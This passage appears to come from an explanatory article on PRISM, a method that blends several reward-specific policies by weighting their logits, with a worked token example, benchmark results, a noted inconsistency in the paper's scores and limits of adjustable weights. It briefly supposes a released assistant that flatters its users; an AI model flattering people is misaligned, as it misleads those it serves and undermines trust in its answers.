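The policies all use the same language model, but each has its own prefix, a set of learned numbers that the model receives along with the user's question. An extra "negative" policy learns to produce answers that fail on at least one reward, so that the method can steer away from them. For every possible next token, each policy produces a logit, a score that determines how likely the token is. PRISM combines the logits:

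z = α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ − γz₋

Each α is the weight on one reward's policy, and γ is the weight on the negative policy. The α values add up to 1 + γ.

Suppose the next word could begin either a frank answer or a flattering one. The problem-solving policy scores the frank word 2 points higher, the pleasing policy scores the flattering word 1 point higher, and the negative policy, whose scores are subtracted, puts the flattering word 3 points higher. With weights of 0.7 on solving, 0.35 on pleasing and 0.05 on the negative policy, the frank word leads by 1.4 − 0.35 + 0.15 = 1.2, which gives it a probability of 77 per cent. If the developers swap the first two weights, which they can do without retraining the model, the lead falls to 0.15 and the probability to 54 per cent.

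Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they measured how many answers were both correct and in the required format:

| Model | Best other method | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 9.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5% | 28.6% |

Most of the large gain for the DeepSeek model came from better formatting. Its accuracy with PRISM was 33.0 per cent, compared with 30.8 for the best alternative. The headline results also appear to contain an error. The paper gives PRISM an overall score of 71.3 on the smaller Qwen model, 8 points ahead of the next method, but the format and accuracy figures behind that score average about 65.9, a lead of 2.6. PRISM was slightly ahead on tests of both helpfulness and safety.

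To test whether the weights gave control over the results, the researchers compared three settings, each with a weight of 0.55 on one policy and 0.25 on the other two. Correctness, formatting and length were each highest when their own policy had the largest weight. This is encouraging after the experiments in which raising a weight lowered the score it was meant to raise, but three settings on one benchmark can't show whether the weights would work as well at other settings or on other benchmarks.

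Developers still need to choose some weights before training starts, because PRISM learns from answers that the combined policy writes. When Liang and colleagues had each policy learn from its own answers instead, overall tool-use accuracy fell from 53.5 to 52.5 per cent. Memory use and computation also grow with the number of policies.

Combining policies doesn't automatically solve the problem of the balanced assistant either. In theory, PRISM's ideal combined policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, minus one penalty for drift and another for failing on any single reward. Without the second penalty, the bold and timid assistants would still beat the balanced one. If that penalty is γ times the gap between 1 and an answer's lowest score, the balanced assistant wins at equal weights, ignoring drift, only when γ is above 0.125. The three settings in the experiment all used a γ of 0.05.

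*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* makes the trade-off between reward and harm even later, only when the model answers, and leaves the original model unchanged. Either method would let developers respond faster to distribution shift. For example, if a released assistant turned out to flatter people, developers could lower a weight immediately instead of training a new version.

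Each new setting of the weights produces a policy that may behave in ways nobody has tested, even if other settings gave good results. Developers who let users adjust the weights still need to find a safe range for each one before release.
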